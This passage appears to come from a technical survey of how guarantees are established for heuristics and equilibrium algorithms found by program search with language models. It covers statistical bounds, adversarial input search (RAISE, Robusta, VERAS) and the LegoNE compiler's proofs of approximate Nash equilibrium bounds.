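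A large enough test on new inputs can give a proved bound on a heuristic's average performance. Suppose each input gets a score between 0 and 1. For bin packing, the score could be the lower bound divided by the number of bins used. If the test inputs are *n* independent draws from some source, and the program was fixed before anybody drew them, then Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(measured average is off by *t* or more) ≤ 2·exp(−2*nt*²).

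Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for *t* gives the error at 95% confidence:

*t* = √(ln 40 / 2*n*).

For 10,000 inputs the margin of error is √(3.69/20,000), or about 0.014. A program that scores 0.95 on 10,000 new inputs therefore has a true average between 0.936 and 0.964, with 95% confidence. This margin doesn't depend on the length or quality of the code, and nobody has to understand the code to calculate it.

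The calculation is invalid for the inputs that the search itself used, because the search keeps whichever program did best on them and may have picked a lucky one. A valid bound has to hold for every program that the search could have picked. There are 2²⁰⁰⁰ programs of 2,000 bits, which is 250 characters, about the length of the shortened FunSearch rule shown earlier. The chance that at least one of them has a misleading average is at most the sum of their individual chances. Setting 2²⁰⁰⁰ × 2·exp(−2*nt*²) to 0.05 gives

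*t* = √((2,000·ln 2 + ln 40) / 2*n*),

which for 10,000 inputs is √(1,390/20,000), or about 0.26. A score of 0.95 on those inputs guarantees only that the true average is above 0.68.

| How the program was chosen | Test inputs | Error at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed before anyone drew the inputs | 10,000 | 0.014 |
| Best of a million programs, all written before anyone drew the inputs | 10,000 | 0.030 |
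| Any program of 2,000 bits, chosen using these inputs | 10,000 | 0.26 |
| Any program of 2,000 bits, chosen using these inputs | 3.8 million | 0.014 |

The second row uses the same formula with a million programs in place of 2²⁰⁰⁰. It applies when the designer generates all the programs before scoring any of them, then picks the best. In a program search, the model receives earlier scores before it writes the next program, so later programs depend on the inputs. Counting only the programs the model wrote is therefore no longer valid.

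The 0.26 is an upper limit, and the real drop on new inputs is often much smaller. But confirming that requires new inputs, and 10,000 of those give as good a bound as 3.8 million old ones. Inputs count as new only for the first test, because a designer who changes the program after seeing the result and then tests it on the same inputs has started to select on them.

Small tests give weak bounds even on new inputs. For Ojaghi and colleagues' 150 cases, Hoeffding's formula gives a margin of error of 0.11, while the evolved rule beat random search by only 0.006. They instead compared the two methods on each case, since the difference between two methods on the same case usually varies much less than the scores themselves. They found that a gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.008). This is evidence about which method is better on average, but not a guarantee like Hoeffding's.

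All these bounds concern the average over one source of inputs, and an average can hide rare failures. If a program fails on a share *p* of inputs, the chance of seeing no failure in 10,000 draws is (1 − *p*)^10,000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.0003. So if a program handles 10,000 new inputs without failing, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most 0.03%. A service that handles a million inputs a day could still fail on 300 of them. The source can also change. A warehouse that switches to shipping a single product would produce lists of identical items, like the list of 65s, every day.

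### Searching for bad inputs

Random draws rarely produce inputs on which the current best program does badly, so several groups search for such inputs, add them to the test set and continue the program search.

*RAISE* (Liu, Figalli and colleagues, 2026) does this for online bin packing. Its program search starts with five lists of Weibull-distributed item sizes. Every five rounds, a second search, which uses no language model, looks for the distribution of item sizes that makes the current best rule waste the most space. It builds candidates by mixing nine basic shapes, such as a flat distribution or one with two peaks, and keeps them within a set distance of the original lists. *RAISE* then adds the worst candidate to the test set and rescores all stored rules.

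They tested the results on five kinds of distribution that weren't in the original lists. The table shows how many more bins each rule used than the lower bound, both for lists of 5,000 items with bins of capacity 200 and averaged over twelve combinations of list length and bin capacity.

| Rule | 5,000 items, capacity 200 | All twelve combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Best fit | 1.95% | 2.10% |
| Evolution of Heuristics, scored only on the original lists | 4.78% | 5.44% |
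| RAISE | 1.67% | 1.95% |

Without the search for bad inputs, RAISE's average rose to 3.60%, so most of its advantage over other evolved rules probably comes from that search. Its advantage over best fit is much smaller. On lists of 1,000 items, best fit did better at three of the four capacities. Liu and colleagues also tried four values for the allowed distance. On the lists with capacity 200, only two of those values beat best fit, and the better one gave the 1.67%.

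How the second search builds bad inputs makes a large difference. When Liu and colleagues replaced the nine shapes with simple random changes, the average excess was 3.98%. When they instead skipped the step that pulls candidates back towards the original lists, it was 5.96%. Both results are worse than using no bad inputs. Liu and colleagues explain the second result by saying that the program search adapted to extreme lists and did worse on typical ones.

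RAISE proves no bound on the worst case. Each search for bad inputs keeps only eight candidates and runs for four rounds, so it can easily miss worse inputs. The program search also ranks rules by their average score on the collected lists, because ranking them by their worst score made the selection unstable.

In *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs*, Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues (2025) used a stronger method to find bad inputs for a heuristic that Microsoft uses to route traffic through its network. The heuristic sends every small demand along its shortest path and then routes the large ones optimally. It does badly when many small demands fill a link that a few large demands also need.

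MetaOpt can find such cases. Given mathematical descriptions of the heuristic and of the optimal solution, it solves an optimization problem to find the set of demands with the largest gap between the two. An extension finds regions of bad inputs. Karimi and colleagues' system, Robusta, then has a language model suggest improvements and runs a FunSearch-style search for a separate heuristic in each region. For the region with a few large demands, the model wrote a heuristic that serves the large demands first. An operator can choose a heuristic based on the current demands, or run several in parallel and keep the best answer.

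On a network of 20 nodes, Karimi and colleagues compared Robusta with FunSearch on 1,500 bad inputs that neither search had used. The largest gap for Robusta's heuristics was 0.5% of the original heuristic's largest gap, compared with 14% for FunSearch's. The average gaps were 0.01% and 2.07%, respectively, and the running times were about the same.

These 1,500 inputs are bad for the original heuristic. MetaOpt needs a mathematical description of whatever it analyses, and the language models the researchers tried couldn't write one for their own heuristics. So the researchers searched for bad inputs once, at the start, and used them throughout. The new heuristics clearly fixed the old weaknesses, but nobody has searched for weaknesses in the new heuristics in the same way. On a network of 196 nodes, a heuristic that Robusta had developed on a smaller network reduced the largest gap from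 46% to 27%, which is still large.

One can also search for faults in a single answer. *VERAS* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies how coding agents, language models that write and run programs on their own, handle planning problems. In one task, an agent had to schedule 36 operations in several rooms that share one robotic device. Its program ignored that the device can't be in two rooms at once. The tests the agent wrote didn't check for this either, so the impossible schedule passed.

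The VERAS system first runs fixed checks for the requirements it knows about. If these don't cover everything, a second agent, which hasn't seen the first agent's work in progress, looks for requirements that the answer breaks. VERAS passed 46 of 107 benchmark tasks, where a pass requires a valid answer of reasonable quality. The published result for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with the same model is 38. On six hard tasks, VERAS passed five with the second agent and none without it.

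Ma and colleagues don't treat these numbers as an unbiased estimate for new tasks, because they used the benchmark while developing VERAS. They also ran each variant on the six tasks only once and didn't rerun Codex under matched conditions. A second agent based on the same model may still misread a requirement in the same way as the first.

### When finding nothing proves something

The thirteen bins in the example above prove that the evolved rule's ratio is at least 2.17. A search that finds nothing worse doesn't give an upper bound, because an input it didn't try could be worse. The same is true when agents look for faults in a schedule. More attempts don't help much, because a search that tried a billion random lists a second for a year would cover less than one in 10¹⁷ of the lists of 18 items with whole-number sizes from 20 to 100.

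A search for bad inputs is more likely to succeed if it concentrates on simple patterns, such as the two blocks of equal items in the list of 20s and 65s. There are fewer than a million lists with two such blocks of at most twelve items each and item sizes from 20 to 100, so a laptop can try them all. Doing so proves nothing about lists with three different sizes.

Even an exhaustive search covers only the inputs in its range. Searching the 11,110 short lists counted earlier would give a worst ratio of 1.5 for first-fit, but the worst ratio over all inputs is 1.7.

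An exact optimization method can cover a much larger range of inputs without trying each one. It divides the range into parts, computes a limit on how bad the heuristic can be in each part, and discards a part once its limit is below the worst case already found. If a tool like MetaOpt finishes this process, the largest gap it reports is the proven worst case for that heuristic on that network, across all demands in the range. If it stops early, the limits on the remaining parts still give a valid but looser bound. The result doesn't carry over to a network with more nodes, which needs a new and usually slower calculation.

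## Turning an algorithm into an optimization problem whose answer is its guarantee

MetaOpt's calculation covers one network at a time, but LegoNE, the symbolic compiler for equilibrium algorithms, produces a bound on regret that holds for every game. It turns an algorithm into an optimization problem whose size doesn't depend on the size of the game, and the solution gives the bound. Ordinary testing reveals little about the worst case for these algorithms. *The Search-and-Mix Paradigm in Approximate Nash Equilibrium Algorithms* (Deng, Li and Li, 2023) cites an experiment with two million random games in which the regret came near even a third of the proved bound in only two games.

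### Programs made of building blocks

Deng, Li and Li (2024), in *A Computer-aided Approach for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, introduced the LegoNE language, which looks like a small version of Python. A program is a list of assignments. Each line calls a building block on strategies that earlier lines produced and gives the result a new name. Every strategy has a type, p1 for the row player or p2 for the column player, and the compiler rejects a program that puts a row strategy where a column strategy belongs. The 2006 algorithm with the guarantee of 0.5 needs four calls:

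```
def algorithm():
    i: p1 = Random1()              # any row strategy
    j: p2 = BestResponse2(i)       # column player's best reply to i
    k: p1 = BestResponse1(j)       # row player's best reply to j
    r: p1 = UniformMixing1(i, k)   # half i, half k
    return r, j
```

A person has to define each block before a program can use it. The definition contains no instructions for computing the result. It only lists properties that the result has:

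```
def BestResponse1(s: p2) -> p1:
    constraints = [ forall(x: p1).( U1(x, s) <= U1(best, s) ) ]
    return best
```

`U1(x, s)` is the row player's average payoff when the row player plays `x` and the column player plays `s`. The constraint means that no row strategy earns more against `s` than `best` does. In the 1960s, Floyd and Hoare developed this way of describing a program by what each step guarantees.

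The main blocks come from two decades of research on approximate equilibria.

| Block | What it produces | Property that people wrote for it |
|---|---|---|
| Random | any strategy | none |
| BestResponse | a best reply to the opponent's strategy | no other reply earns more |
| UniformMixing | an equal mix of given strategies | payoffs are averages, and the other player's regret is at most an average |
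| ZeroSumNE | an equilibrium of a game in which one player wins what the other loses | neither player can shift the result in their own favour |
| StationaryPoint | a pair of strategies at which no small change lowers the larger regret | an inequality for every pair of comparison strategies |
| OptimalMixing | the mix of given strategies with the smallest maximum regret | the regret is at most a formula in the regrets of the unmixed pairs |

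Each block runs in polynomial time, in some cases with a small error that the user chooses. A program calls a fixed number of blocks, so it also runs in polynomial time. The compiler therefore only has to bound the regret.

### The proof of 1/2, line by line

Let u₁(x, y) and u₂(x, y) be the payoffs of the row and the column player. M₁(y) is the most that the row player can earn against y, and M₂(x) is the most that the column player can earn against x. The regrets are then f₁(x, y) = M₁(y) − u₁(x, y) and f₂(x, y) = M₂(x) − u₂(x, y). The four lines of the program have these properties:

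1. The strategy i can be anything, so it has no property.
2. For every column strategy y, u₂(i, y) ≤ u₂(i, j).
3. For every row strategy x, u₁(x, j) ≤ u₁(k, j).
4. For every column strategy y, u₁(r, y) = ½u₁(i, y) + ½u₁(k, y), the same holds for u₂, and f₂(r, y) ≤ ½f₂(i, y) + ½f₂(k, y).

The last inequality holds because the column player must choose one reply to the mix r, and no single reply can earn more than the average of the best payoffs against i and k separately.

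The compiler also adds facts that are true of every game. Payoffs and regrets lie between 0 and 1, and a player's best available payoff is at least what any particular strategy earns.

These properties still range over infinitely many strategies. The compiler reduces them to a finite list by *instantiation*, which replaces each "for every" with the strategies that the program builds. The row strategies here are i, k and r, so line 3 becomes u₁(i, j) ≤ u₁(k, j) and u₁(r, j) ≤ u₁(k, j), plus the trivial case for k itself. The compiler also substitutes the strategy that makes the left side largest, which gives M₁(j) ≤ u₁(k, j). M₁(j) is the best available payoff, so it can't be less than u₁(k, j), and the two are equal. Similarly, line 2 gives M₂(i) = u₂(i, j).

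The compiler substitutes a maximum only when the strategy appears once in the property. Suppose a property requires u₁(x, j) + u₂(x, j) to be at most 1 for every x, and Top gives payoffs of 1 and 0 while Bottom gives 0 and 1. Both rows satisfy the property, but the two maxima add up to 2, because u₁ is largest in Top and u₂ is largest in Bottom.

The remaining inequalities contain terms such as u₁(i, j), whose values depend on the game. *Forgetting* replaces each distinct term with a plain variable and drops everything else about it. The compiler also creates separate variables for the regrets, but writing the regrets as differences leaves only ten variables. The last column shows their values in the example game from the first section, where i is Top, j is Left and k is Bottom.

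| Variable | Term it replaces | Example game |
|---|---|---|
| a | u₁(i, j) | 0.2 |
| b | u₁(k, j) | 0.8 |
| c | u₁(r, j) | 0.5 |
| d | u₂(i, j) | 0.9 |
| e | u₂(k, j) | 0.1 |
| g | u₂(r, j) | 0.5 |
| A | M₁(j) | 0.8 |
| B | M₂(i) | 0.9 |
| C | M₂(k) | 0.9 |
| D | M₂(r) | 0.6 |

The algorithm has now become this problem:

```
maximize    the larger of A − c and D − g
subject to  B = d                               (line 2)
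            a ≤ b,  c ≤ b,  A = b               (line 3)
            c = (a + b)/2,  g = (d + e)/2       (line 4)
            D − g ≤ (B − d)/2 + (C − e)/2       (line 4)
            e ≤ C,  g ≤ D,  and every variable between 0 and 1
```

The optimization problem is small enough to solve by hand. The row player's regret is A − c = b − (a + b)/2 = (b − a)/2, which is at most ½. Since B = d, the column player's regret D − g is at most (C − e)/2, which is also at most ½. Setting a = 0, b = A = 1, c = ½ and all the other variables to 0 satisfies every constraint and gives a regret of exactly ½. The maximum regret is therefore ½, which is the algorithm's guarantee.

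### Why the answer covers every game

Any run of the algorithm on a game of any size produces particular strategies i, j, k and r. Each variable can be given the value that its term has in that game. These ten values satisfy all the constraints, because each block's property holds for all strategies, including the ones the compiler substituted, and forgetting only changes names. The values therefore form a *feasible point*, where the quantity to maximize equals the actual regret of the algorithm's answer. The maximum is ½, so the regret is at most ½.

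In the example game, the ten numbers in the table satisfy every constraint and give a regret of 0.3. A game with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns has two million payoffs, but running the algorithm on it also produces just ten numbers, and they satisfy the same constraints.

The argument still works when a property leaves something unspecified. The StationaryPoint property guarantees that a suitable weight ρ exists but doesn't give its value. The compiler therefore treats ρ as another variable and maximizes over it too, which allows for the worst possible value. An if-statement gives a property with several alternatives, each consisting of a condition and the inequalities that hold under it. One can solve a separate problem for each alternative and take the largest answer.

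### Bounding the best mix

The 2006 algorithm mixes its two rows half and half in every game. In the example game, playing Top with probability 0.4 would be better, since both players would have a regret of 0.24. In 2023, Deng and colleagues noticed that all the known two-player algorithms first search for a few strategies and then mix them with weights chosen for the worst case. They replaced the second step with a procedure that finds the best weights for each game.

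This can't make a guarantee worse, but it makes the analysis harder because the weights now vary from game to game. Their solution was to bound the regrets by straight lines. Suppose the column player plays j and the row player plays i with probability α and k otherwise. Each player's regret is at most the weighted average of that player's regrets at the two ends. At i the column player's regret is 0, because j is the best reply to i, and the row player has some regret p. At k the row player's regret is 0 and the column player has some regret q. The regrets of the mix are therefore at most αp and (1 − α)q. These limits are equal at α = q/(p + q), where both are

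pq/(p + q).

The formula's value is largest when p and q are both 1, which gives ½ again. In the example game, p is 0.6 and q is 0.8, so the formula gives an upper bound of 0.34 on the true value, 0.24.

A better search step lowers the bound. One algorithm from 2007, with the best mix added at the end, works like this:

1. Make a new game in which the row player tries to maximize the difference between the two payoffs (row minus column) and the column player tries to minimize it. Find its equilibrium (x, y), which a computer can do efficiently.
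2. Compute both players' regrets at (x, y) in the original game. Suppose the row player's regret is the larger one and call it *g*. Otherwise, swap the players.
3. Find the row player's best reply r to y, then the column player's best reply b to r.
4. Find the best mix of x and r for the row player and of y and b for the column player.

If the row player switches from x to r, their payoff rises by *g*. The row player's payoff minus the column player's can't rise, because x was the best choice in the new game. So the column player's payoff must also rise by at least *g*. At (r, y), the column player's regret is therefore at most 1 − *g*, and the row player has no regret. At (r, b), the column player has no regret, and the row player's is at most 1. By the formula above, with p = 1 and q = 1 − *g*, some mix of y and b against r has a regret of at most (1 − *g*)/(2 − *g*).

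The algorithm could also leave x and y unmixed, with regret *g*. Its regret is therefore at most the smaller of *g* and (1 − *g*)/(2 − *g*). The first rises with *g* and the second falls, so the worst case is where they are equal. That happens when *g*² − 3*g* + 1 = 0, or *g* = (3 − √5)/2, about 0.38197.

The solution also gives conditions that a worst-case game must satisfy. For example, both players must have a regret of 0.38197 at (x, y), and the row player's regret at (r, b) must be 1. These conditions help researchers build games on which an algorithm does this badly. The method also makes it easy to try variations. If the first step gives the column player's payoffs half their weight, the bound rises from 0.382 to 0.438. Deng and colleagues showed that equal weights are best.

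In 2023 a person still had to find the relations between regrets, such as the limit of 1 − *g*, for each algorithm before a program could do the rest. In LegoNE a person writes the property of ZeroSumNE once, and if a program contains r, the compiler substitutes r into that property and gets the same relation. The property for OptimalMixing applies the straight-line bound to every case where one player's strategy is fixed and the other player mixes two strategies, and takes the smallest result.

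### Why the bound can be too high

Some feasible points match no game, because so much about the game has been forgotten. In the problem for the 2006 algorithm, set C to 1 and all the column player's other variables (B, D, d, e and g) to 0. This satisfies every constraint. But B = 0 means the column player earns nothing against i, whatever they do, and C = 1 means some column earns 1 against k. That column earns ½ against the equal mix r, so in a real game D would be at least ½, not 0.

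This does no harm here because the changed table in the first section is a real game with a regret of ½. In another program, the maximum may lie at an impossible point, making the compiled bound higher than the algorithm's real worst case. According to Li and Li, the result is the best bound the constraints allow, not necessarily the best for the algorithm. *Automating approximation analysis*, the 2025 journal version of the search-and-mix work, nevertheless describes its bounds as tight. Chen, Deng and colleagues separately used specific worst-case games to prove that the guarantees of 0.3393 and 1/3 are tight for their respective algorithms.

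The tightness of the bound depends on the properties that people write. If UniformMixing lacked the inequality about the other player's regret, nothing would link D to the other best payoffs. D could then be 1 while g is 0, and the compiler would report a bound of 1 for the same algorithm. That bound is useless because it holds for any algorithm.

LegoNE's property for OptimalMixing loses information in a similar way. One example is a game in which each player chooses heads or tails. The row player gets 1 if the choices match, the column player gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0. Whichever sides they choose, the loser has a regret of 1 and the winner has a regret of 0.

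| How the regret is computed | Result |
|---|---|
| Best mix for both players | 0 |
| Best mix when only one player mixes | 1/3 |
| Straight-line bound when only one player mixes | 1/2 |

OptimalMixing would find the exact equilibrium, in which both players toss fair coins, but its written property guarantees only ½. A more detailed property can close some of this gap. Li and Li also analysed pairs in which both players mix for their own algorithm, and measured how far the true regret falls below the straight lines.

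Another way to tighten a bound is to have the program build extra strategies that it never returns, so that the compiler can substitute them into the other blocks' properties. Li and Li's algorithm builds two strategies that only their proof uses.

### Nine known algorithms

Li and colleagues tested LegoNE on every polynomial-time algorithm they knew of for approximate equilibria in games with a fixed number of players. Eight are for two players. The ninth is for three and uses a standard extension that turns a two-player guarantee of ε into a three-player guarantee of 1/(2 − ε), so 1/3 becomes 0.6. In LegoNE, they represented the whole two-player algorithm as a single block, with its proved guarantee as the block's property.

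The compiled bounds matched the published ones to within 0.00001. The programs had at most 52 lines, including the definitions of the blocks, and each took less than 80 seconds on a laptop. In the table, "+ δ" marks the small adjustable error.

| Guarantee and year | Original proof | Search-and-mix program | LegoNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (2006) | 1 page | 1.4 s | 22.6 s |
| 0.5 (2006) | half a page | 0.1 s | 4.3 s |
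| 0.38197 + δ (2007) | 1 page | 2.0 s | 31.1 s |
| 0.38197 (2007) | 1 page | 4.6 s | 11.8 s |
| 0.38197 (2016) | 2 pages | 3.4 s | 65.9 s |
| 0.36392 (2007) | 6 pages | 484.2 s | 1.4 s |
| 0.33933 + δ (2007) | 7 pages | 6.3 s | 13.9 s |
| 1/3 + δ (2022) | 13 pages | 15.7 s | 79.6 s |
| 0.6 + δ, three players (2022) | | not tried | 8.3 s |

The proofs had become long enough that mistakes could go unnoticed. According to Deng and colleagues, the proof in a preliminary version of the 1/3 result was wrong.

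Li and colleagues had to do some of the work manually. The compiler doesn't support if-statements, so for algorithms that have them, they entered one branch and relied on the symmetry between the players for the other. It doesn't support square roots either, so they worked out the optimization problem for the 0.36392 algorithm by hand, and the 1.4 seconds is only the time taken to solve it. For the algorithms with guarantees of 0.75 and 0.38197 + δ, they supplied a different property for OptimalMixing, in which both players shift from one strategy to another at the same rate. This property follows the original proofs, but the resulting optimization problem takes much longer to solve, so the compiler doesn't normally use it.

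The compiled bounds matched the published ones for all nine algorithms, which is good evidence for the blocks they use. A lower bound would have pointed to a false property or a faulty solver, at least where the published bound is known to be tight, and a higher one would have meant that the properties were too weak. But the properties came from the proofs of these same algorithms, so it is less surprising that they were strong enough to reproduce the bounds. A new combination of the same blocks could still have a looser bound.

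### Stationary points and games with many players

The algorithms with guarantees of 0.33933 and 1/3 depend on StationaryPoint. Its procedure starts from any pair of strategies and repeatedly shifts both players a little in the direction that lowers the larger regret fastest. It stops when no direction helps. At the resulting pair (x₁, x₂) both players have the same regret *f*, and there are strategies y₁ and y₂ and a weight ρ between 0 and 1 such that, for every pair (x₁′, x₂′),

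```
f ≤      ρ  [ u₁(y₁, x₂′) − u₁(x₁, x₂′) − u₁(x₁′, x₂) + u₁(x₁, x₂) ]
    + (1−ρ) [ u₂(x₁′, y₂) − u₂(x₁′, x₂) − u₂(x₁, x₂′) + u₂(x₁, x₂) ].
```

The right-hand side comes from the rate at which the larger regret changes as the players move towards (x₁′, x₂′). The StationaryPoint property is powerful because it has two free strategies, one for each player. In a program with three row strategies and three column strategies, a BestResponse property gives three comparisons, all about one player's payoffs. The StationaryPoint property gives nine, and each links the payoffs of both players. Deng and colleagues gave this as the reason their 2024 three-player algorithm, which makes two StationaryPoint calls, improved on 0.6.

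Li and colleagues also applied their method to *polymatrix games*, in which any number of players sit on a network and each player's payoff is a sum over games with their neighbours. The one polynomial-time algorithm they knew of for these games finds a stationary point x, a list with one strategy for every player, and has a guarantee of ½ + δ. Its property says that for every alternative list x′ there is some player *n* with

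*f* ≤ Mₙ(x′) − uₙ(x, x′) − uₙ(x′, x) + uₙ(x, x) + δ.

Here *f* is the largest regret at x, uₙ(x, x′) is player *n*'s payoff when *n* follows x and everyone else follows x′, and Mₙ(x′) is the most *n* can earn against x′.

The number of players is unlimited and the compiler would need a variable for each one, so Li and colleagues used the same variables for all players. They substituted first x and then x̄, the list in which every player gives a best reply to x. If the player's regret is R, the first substitution gives *f* ≤ R + δ and the second gives *f* ≤ 1 − R + δ, so *f* can't exceed ½ + δ.

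This step has a gap, because the two inequalities may hold for different players. Suppose one player has a regret of 1 and another has a regret of 0. The inequality for x holds for the first player and the inequality for x̄ can hold for the second, so *f* could still be 1.

The bound itself is correct, because the original proof substitutes the list halfway between x and x̄. The player's own regret then cancels, leaving at most half of Mₙ(x̄) − uₙ(x, x̄), plus δ. This is at most ½ + δ for every player, so it doesn't matter which player the inequality holds for. Forgetting is safe when each term has its own variable, as in the 2006 example, but not when one variable stands for several different numbers.

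### Vertex cover

The second extension is to a problem outside game theory, finding the smallest *vertex cover* of a network. A vertex cover is a set of nodes that includes at least one end of every link. No polynomial-time algorithm can find the smallest one in general unless P = NP. A standard approximation algorithm uses linear programming to efficiently give each node a number between 0 and 1, so that the numbers at the two ends of every link add up to at least 1 and the total over all nodes is as small as possible. It then selects every node whose number is at least ½.

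In a triangle, each node gets ½ and the total is 1.5. The algorithm selects all three nodes, although two would be enough, so its answer is 1.5 times the optimum.

The method needs only two properties:

- The total of the numbers is at most the size of the smallest cover, because a cover is also a valid choice of numbers, with 1 for the selected nodes and 0 for the rest.
- Each node counts for 1 if selected and 0 if not, and this is at most twice its number, because the algorithm selects a node only if its number is at least ½.

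The second property holds at every node, in a network of any size. Adding it up over all nodes gives an inequality between totals, which can be treated as variables. If *a* is the number of selected nodes, *b* the total of the numbers and *c* the size of the smallest cover, then *a* ≤ 2*b* and *b* ≤ *c*, so *a* ≤ 2*c* and the approximation ratio is at most 2. Unlike the shortcut for polymatrix games, this one is valid, because inequalities that hold at each node still hold when added together.

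An algorithm that selected no nodes would satisfy the same two properties, so a separate proof is needed that the selected nodes cover every link. Li and colleagues left this proof out of their example. This holds because the numbers on a link's two nodes add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is at least ½, and the algorithm selects that node.

Li and colleagues worked out both extensions by hand, without a compiler for either kind of problem. They suggest that similar languages could help with the security of cryptographic systems or the stability of control systems, but they haven't built any.

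### What rests on people and on the solver

The compiler cannot check whether the written properties are true. For example, one plausible but false property is that when both players mix two pairs of strategies half and half, each player's regret is at most the average of their regrets in the two pairs. This is true when only one player's strategy differs between the pairs. Suppose both players get 0 unless they choose the same option, the first option gives 1 to the row player and 0.5 to the column player, and the second gives 0.5 and 1. Agreeing on either option is an exact equilibrium, so the average regret is 0. If both players toss fair coins instead, the row player gets 0.375 on average but would get 0.5 by always choosing the first option. The row player's regret is therefore 0.125, and by symmetry so is the column player's.

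A false property can exclude the points of real games, and the maximum over the remaining points may then be too low. A true property can also describe something slightly different from what the computer runs. The StationaryPoint property for two players describes an exact stationary point, but the polynomial-time procedure only comes close to one, which is why δ appears in the guarantees. Li and Li included these approximation errors in the properties they wrote for their own algorithm and accounted for them in a separate step of the proof.

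Solver errors can also make a guarantee look better than it is. LegoNE passes its optimization problems to NMaximize, a numerical routine in Mathematica. On nonlinear problems, such a routine can stop at a local maximum that is lower than the true maximum, so the value it returns is only a lower bound. For example, if the search for the 0.38197 algorithm stopped at *g* = 0.3, it would report a guarantee of 0.3.

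Li and colleagues repeated each optimization on a second computer. This can catch accidental errors but is less likely to catch a missed maximum, because the same routine with the same settings will often stop in the same place. For three-player games they also raised the arithmetic precision from 20 to 60 digits, which reduces rounding errors but doesn't show that the routine has found the maximum. They write that computing a bound in LegoNE is equivalent to proving it, but this is true only if the solver also proves that its answer is the maximum.

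Exact methods can establish such a bound. Tarski proved that a computer can decide the truth of any statement built from finitely many real variables, arithmetic, comparisons and logical terms such as "for all" and "or". "Every point that satisfies these constraints has a regret of at most 0.5" is such a statement. Deng and colleagues estimated in 2024 that finding an unknown bound to within 0.01 this way, by repeatedly halving the range, would take at least seven runs. Each run can be very slow, so they used a numerical solver instead. A single exact run could then confirm the solver's value, or one slightly above it.

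Published proofs already confirm the solver's answers for the nine known algorithms, but a new algorithm has no such proof to compare with. Li and Li therefore used numerical search only to guess the value 0.30954 for their new algorithm, and then proved the bound with computer checks in exact arithmetic.

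## The new algorithms for approximate Nash equilibria

Between 2006 and 2022, researchers lowered the best guarantee for two-player games from 0.75 to 1/3. In the table, "+ δ" again marks the small adjustable error.

| Year | Guarantee | Where the strategies come from |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 0.75 | the two players' favourite cells |
| 2006 | 0.5 | a best reply, then a best reply to that |
| 2007 | 0.38197 + δ | mixes of many options instead of two |
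| 2007 | 0.36392 | the equilibrium of a related zero-sum game |
| 2007 | 0.3393 + δ | a stationary point |
| 2022 | 1/3 + δ | a stationary point and a best reply to an equal mix |

The proof for 0.75 is short. Each player tosses a coin to choose between two cells, the one with the row player's highest payoff and the one with the column player's highest payoff, and plays the row or column containing the chosen cell. Both choose the row player's best cell a quarter of the time, so the row player earns on average at least a quarter of their highest payoff, and their regret is at most 0.75. The same holds for the column player.

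The 0.5 algorithm also mixes at most two options per player. Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou, in *Progress in Approximate Nash Equilibria*, point out that guaranteeing less than 0.5 requires strategies that mix more than about log *n* of a player's *n* options. Their 0.382 algorithm uses larger mixes. *New Algorithms for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* then reached 0.36392 by solving a single linear program and adjusting the result. The stationary-point method of Tsaknakis and Spirakis later brought the guarantee to 0.3393, and the next improvement, of only 0.006, took fifteen years.

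### What a model found with LegoNE

Li and colleagues gave a language model the LegoNE language and only building blocks from before 2007, the year of the 0.3393 algorithm. In each round, the model wrote a program, and the compiler returned either a proved bound or an error message. The program from the second round had a guarantee of 1/3 + δ, the same as the best algorithm people had found.

They describe this as rediscovering the 2022 algorithm, but "matching" it would be more accurate, because the model's program has a different structure. The 2022 paper was public and could have been in the model's training data, but a copied algorithm would probably have looked like the original. Even so, training on the paper would have given the model the information that 1/3 was possible, and the prompts contained advice on algorithm design from human experts. The experiment therefore can't show how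 a model would have done in 2007.

The comparison with fifteen years of human work also overstates the model's achievement. The 2022 algorithm combines a stationary point with best replies and equal mixes, all of which researchers had in 2007. To find the right combination, they had to prove a bound for each candidate by hand, which LegoNE's compiler does in about a minute. Finding a good combination takes less insight when each one can be tested that quickly, so much of the credit belongs to the compiler and to the people who wrote its properties.

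The experiment with three players is better evidence of discovery, because the best guarantee from outside the LegoNE project was 0.6 + δ, and the model improved it to 0.5 + δ in 11 rounds. The older guarantee comes from the standard extension of a two-player algorithm with a guarantee of ε, which works like this:

1. Let the third player choose any strategy *s*. The other two now face an ordinary two-player game.
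2. Run the two-player algorithm on that game, so that both have a regret of at most ε.
3. Find the third player's best reply to the result. The third player plays *s* with probability *p* and the best reply otherwise.

The third player's regret is then at most *p*. The other two players' regret is at most ε when the third player plays *s* and at most 1 otherwise, so their average regret is at most *p*ε + 1 − *p*. The two bounds are equal at *p* = 1/(2 − ε), which is 0.6 for ε = 1/3. A perfect two-player algorithm, with ε = 0, would lower this to 0.5. That is the best bound this extension can give, and the model's algorithm already reaches it, up to the small error δ.

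The algorithm achieves this without the extension. It computes a stationary point for all three players at once, mixes some of the resulting strategies in equal proportions, and passes them to OptimalMixing. Over 12 rounds the model wrote seven different algorithms, and only the first used the extension. According to Li and colleagues, no other approach had produced a useful guarantee for more than two players, although a 2024 paper from the LegoNE project had already described a three-player algorithm with a guarantee below 0.6.

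### An algorithm with a guarantee of 0.30954

Tsaknakis and Spirakis had suggested that going below 1/3 might take a radically different method, perhaps one that uses randomness. The algorithm that Li and Li published in October 2026 uses no randomness, and it still starts from their stationary point. It is short enough to write out in full:

```
x, y, a, b = StationaryPoint()
c1, a1 = SimpleMixing(a)
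d1, b1 = SimpleMixing(b)
c2, a2 = SimpleMixing(a1)
d2, b2 = SimpleMixing(b1)
s, t = OptimalMixing(x, a, y, b)
return the pair with the smallest maximum regret among
    (a, c1), (d1, b), (a1, c2), (d2, b1), (s, t)
```

The first line finds a stationary pair (*x*, *y*), at which both players have the same regret *g*. It also returns two more strategies, *a* and *b*. Strategy *b* is the column player's best reply to *x*, and in the cases that matter *a* is the row player's best reply to *y*. OptimalMixing looks for the best pair in which the row player mixes *x* and *a* and the column player mixes *y* and *b*. The strategies *a2* and *b2* appear only in the proof.

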